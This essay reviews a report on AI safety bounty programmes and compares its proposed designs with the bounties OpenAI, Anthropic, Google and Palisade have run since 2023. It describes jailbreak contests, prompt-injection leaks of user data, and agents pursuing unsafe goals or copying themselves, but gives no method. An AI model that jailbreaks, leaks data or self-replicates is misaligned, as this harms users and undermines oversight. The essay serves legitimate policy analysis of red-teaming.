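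### Three possible programmes

Levermore recommended three designs, listed here from most to least promising for reducing catastrophic risks.

| | Evaluator's bounty | Lab contest | Vetted testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | An independent evaluator, perhaps with a bug bounty platform | An AI company, perhaps with a platform | An AI company, perhaps with a platform |
| What wins a prize | Showing a dangerous ability that professional testers had missed | Persuading a panel that a fault matters, or producing behaviour the developer tried to prevent | Broad criteria, which a panel can apply with some discretion |
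| Who takes part | Anyone | Anyone | About 20 invited testers |
| Access | Public versions of models | Public version of one model | Private systems and extra tools |
| Top prize | $1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected cost | $500,000 | $50,000 | $260,000 |
| Staff time, adding up the items | 4 months | About 1 month | 6 months |
| Staff time, stated total | 4 months | 1.5 months | 4 months |

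The individual staff times for the lab contest and the vetted testing don't add up to the stated totals. The totals are probably mistakes, because Levermore says elsewhere that a trial would take one to six months of work, which matches the individual times.

In the evaluator's bounty, an organisation such as ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities, would publish a list of abilities it considered dangerous and pay anyone who got a model to show one. Smaller prizes would go to people who got a model to do something difficult that the evaluator already knew was possible, since that would show talent. Levermore preferred this design partly because it doesn't need an AI company to organise it, and partly because people who had run other AI prizes said that strong researchers put in more time when the criteria are precise. The organiser should still seek the developers' cooperation,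 including a promise not to ban bounty hunters for testing their models.

The prize sizes were guesses. A colleague had suggested $10 million for a pilot prize in alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), and Levermore divided this by ten because finding a dangerous ability seemed less valuable than solving part of the problem. The $500,000 budget would be enough only if nobody won the $1 million top prize.

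The lab contest is an improved version of OpenAI's. It is cheap and easy to run, but its criteria are vaguer, and labs might not want to publish embarrassing results. Adam Gleave suggested a variant in which hunters first propose a fault they think they can demonstrate, and the organiser then sets a reward for it. Hunters would know the reward before doing most of the work, which could attract better people without requiring the organiser to define every fault in advance.

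Applicants for the vetted testing would take skills tests and go through background checks. Those who passed would sign confidentiality agreements and spend a week testing a company's private systems, possibly before release. They might be able to see some of a model's internal workings or train it further. Levermore took the idea partly from Hack the Pentagon, a US Department of Defense bug bounty, and budgeted $60,000 for the testers' expenses and $200,000 for prizes.

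Governments could also run bounties. Levermore thought they might be more credible and have a better democratic claim to decide what risks are acceptable, but expected them to know less about AI safety. Levermore objected to the bounty in the US defence bill partly because teams would be told to run bounties and not other kinds of testing. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists was more favourable, recommending that Congress set up AI safety bounties through the Pentagon's AI office, along with legal protection for independent researchers.

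### Expected benefits

Levermore did not expect individual reports to make a model much safer. The main benefits would be less direct. Clear public examples of AI going wrong might persuade policymakers to take the risks seriously, and bounties could find and train future professional testers.

A company could plausibly also learn from a large number of reports which faults are most common, even if none of them is new. But hunters look for faults that are easy to find and likely to win a prize, so the ones they report most often won't necessarily be the most common in ordinary use.

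Outsiders may sometimes find problems that staff miss. Levermore cites a study of bug bounties by Finifter and colleagues, who found that Google had made 31 awards for flaws in its Chrome browser that it considered clever or novel. One winning entry in a related contest led to a full review of part of Chrome, which uncovered several more flaws.

One person Levermore consulted doubted that charities needed to pay for bounties, at least for misuse of AI, because companies already have good reasons to prevent it. Levermore expected companies to do some of this work but less than would be best for society, since much of the harm would fall on others. That seems right for catastrophic misuse, but it doesn't show that bounties are the best use of a charity's money. Levermore did not compare them in any depth with other uses of the same money and staff, such as audits or incident databases.

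### Risks and replies

Bounties could make AI failures less public if companies pay for examples and keep them confidential. In early 2023, people were posting examples of bad chatbot behaviour online without being paid. Their strange conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot had attracted policymakers' interest while doing very little harm. OpenAI, by contrast, had not released any of its contest entries.

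Levermore replied that audits and internal testing are even more likely to keep findings private. This is true, but the people posting online mostly weren't auditors, so a bounty should be compared with what they would have done without one. His practical advice is a better answer to the objection. He says organisers should commit to a disclosure policy before the contest starts, publish entries by default, and explain publicly why they are withholding any.

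Bounty hunters might also do something dangerous. Professional evaluators test a model in a closed environment, but a member of the public might run a phishing scam on real people or help a model copy itself across the internet. Even a harmless demonstration could teach others how to do harm. Hjalmar Wijk of ARC Evals thought this concern deserved more serious study.

Alex Rice of HackerOne argued that well-funded criminals would find the same weaknesses anyway, so it was better for well-meaning people to find them first. That argument works well for ordinary software, where the developer can usually fix the flaw before many people know about it, but less well for AI models, because a company may have no quick fix. Levermore suggested that in a serious enough case the company could shut off access to the model until it had a fix.

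Rice also thought it very rare for people to learn ethical hacking and then turn to crime. Levermore was inclined to trust the bug bounty industry's experience on this point, though Rice's firm makes its money from bounties.

The vetted testing adds the risk of leaks, including leaks of a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it. Background checks and confidentiality agreements would help, as would software that lets testers run experiments without being able to take the weights away. Another option is a secure room on the company's premises. All of these cost money, and Levermore worried that organisers would skimp on them.

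### Why only a trial

Levermore expected safety bounties to be less successful than bug bounties, even allowing for the smaller size of the AI industry. A software company can often fix a flaw soon after it receives a report, so the bounty hunter gets quick feedback and the company can see what it paid for. Many faults in AI models can't be fixed until a later version. The public also often bears the harm from an AI fault, so the company has less financial reason to pay people to find it.

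Levermore was unsure whether bounties would remain worthwhile as models became more capable, because the models' outputs could become more dangerous while the benefit from finding new testers should shrink over time. Levermore recommended trials, which organisers can stop as soon as problems appear, and an annual review of any programme that continued. The review would cover whether progress in AI had made public testing more dangerous and how much access hunters could safely have. Levermore thought the bounties should stop if the danger became too great, but considered this unlikely.

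Levermore had at first worried that even a trial might be a mistake, because others could copy it and carry on after it had become unsafe, but decided that this was unlikely. Safety bounties wouldn't make money, so they would need support from AI labs or philanthropists, many of whom worried about catastrophic risks. Bias bounties had also stayed small.

### Programmes since 2023

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since set up bounties for finding AI misbehaviour. There is no good evidence that Levermore's report influenced them. The idea was already several years old, and in July 2023, a month before the report was published, leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

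OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public on 25 March 2026. It mainly covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web for a user. For example, OpenAI will pay for a report showing that an attacker's text can make someone's agent leak private data at least half the time. It will also pay for reports of leaks of its own confidential information and of ways around its account restrictions. The program excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

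OpenAI may reward other reports if they show a direct route to user harm and a specific fix. This supports Levermore's view that AI faults are hard to fit into a bounty when nobody can fix them quickly. OpenAI dealt with this largely by paying for the faults that most resemble ordinary software bugs.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an EA Forum post from June 2026, reported that OpenAI had rewarded only six reports since the programme began, which the post dates to July 2025. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. By contrast, Infosecurity Magazine reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's ordinary security bounty had rewarded reports of 409 flaws in just under three years, or about twelve a month.

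The post's author thought the most likely reason for the low number was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also suggested that too few people might know about the programme or that OpenAI might be defining faults narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why. The author also called the 50% rule far too strict, since some failures would do serious damage even if they happened only once. The criticism is fair for the worst harms, although a company needs some way to separate real faults from flukes.

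OpenAI runs separate private programmes for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. These pay for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole set of dangerous questions. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) each offered a top prize of $25,000 and had a fixed application deadline. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI made the programme permanent and raised the prize to $50,000. Applicants describe their experience, and those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement.

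Anthropic has taken a similar approach. It was already running an invitation-only bounty on its released models when it announced a new round to test unreleased safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic tests its "next-generation system for AI safety mitigations"* gives the top reward as $15,000. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* quotes Anthropic's figures for a two-month bounty with the same top reward, in which 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours, or over 16 hours each on average. That is far more than one would expect from a typical HackerOne account, and it suggests that a modest prize can attract serious testers if the task is clear.

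A further invitation-only round ended in May 2025. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) records that participants then moved to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. By June 2026, according to the EA Forum post, Anthropic was offering up to $35,000. Anthropic lists its bounties among the ways it receives reports from outsiders, with separate programmes for its safety filters and for ordinary security flaws.

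The same post describes Google's bounty, which is closer to OpenAI's public programme and pays up to $20,000. It covers agents that take harmful actions or leak private data, but not jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content.

| Programme | Who can take part | Top prize | Closest of Levermore's designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Public, by application | Not stated in the announcement | Lab contest, with narrower criteria |
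| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Vetted applicants | $50,000 | Vetted testing |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Vetted applicants | $35,000 | Vetted testing |
| Google's AI bounty | Hunters reporting eligible flaws | $20,000 | Lab contest, with narrower criteria |
| Palisade's Misalignment Bounty | Public | $1,000 | Between the evaluator's bounty and the lab contest |

The private programmes vet participants, as Levermore recommended for the most sensitive testing, but give them less access than Levermore had in mind. They ask participants to get past a model's safeguards, and their terms do not mention letting participants study its internal workings or train it further. Confidentiality agreements also make it harder for the public to learn from the results, a drawback Levermore had warned about. Confidentiality is probably the right choice for biological weapons, since a detailed public example could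 itself be dangerous.

Levermore would have wanted a yearly safety review when OpenAI moved from fixed rounds to a permanent biology programme. Neither of OpenAI's 2026 announcements mentions one.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the bounty that most closely matched Levermore's preference for independent management and open results. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes how Palisade collected examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals over five weeks in August and September 2025. It received 295 submissions, gave nine awards of between $250 and $1,000, totalling $3,750, and then published the submissions.

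Palisade ran each entry on an agent built from OpenAI's o3 model, used another AI system to pick out apparent misbehaviour, and had people make the final decisions. This let Palisade handle a large number of entries and required each example to work on its own computers. But entrants could keep adjusting a scenario until the agent misbehaved, and Palisade didn't test variations. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that this is different from finding misbehaviour that nobody had set out to provoke. The results show that the agent could behave badly, but not how often it would in normal use.

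Palisade's bounty also rewarded different things from Levermore's favourite design. Its eight criteria included novelty, a threat that non-experts could understand, and "viral potential", whereas Levermore wanted an evaluator to specify dangerous abilities in advance and offer up to $1 million for showing them. None of the programmes in the table does that. The EA Forum post suggests a similar bounty for showing in a controlled setting that a model can copy itself and adapt without help, but calls this "a very underdeveloped idea".
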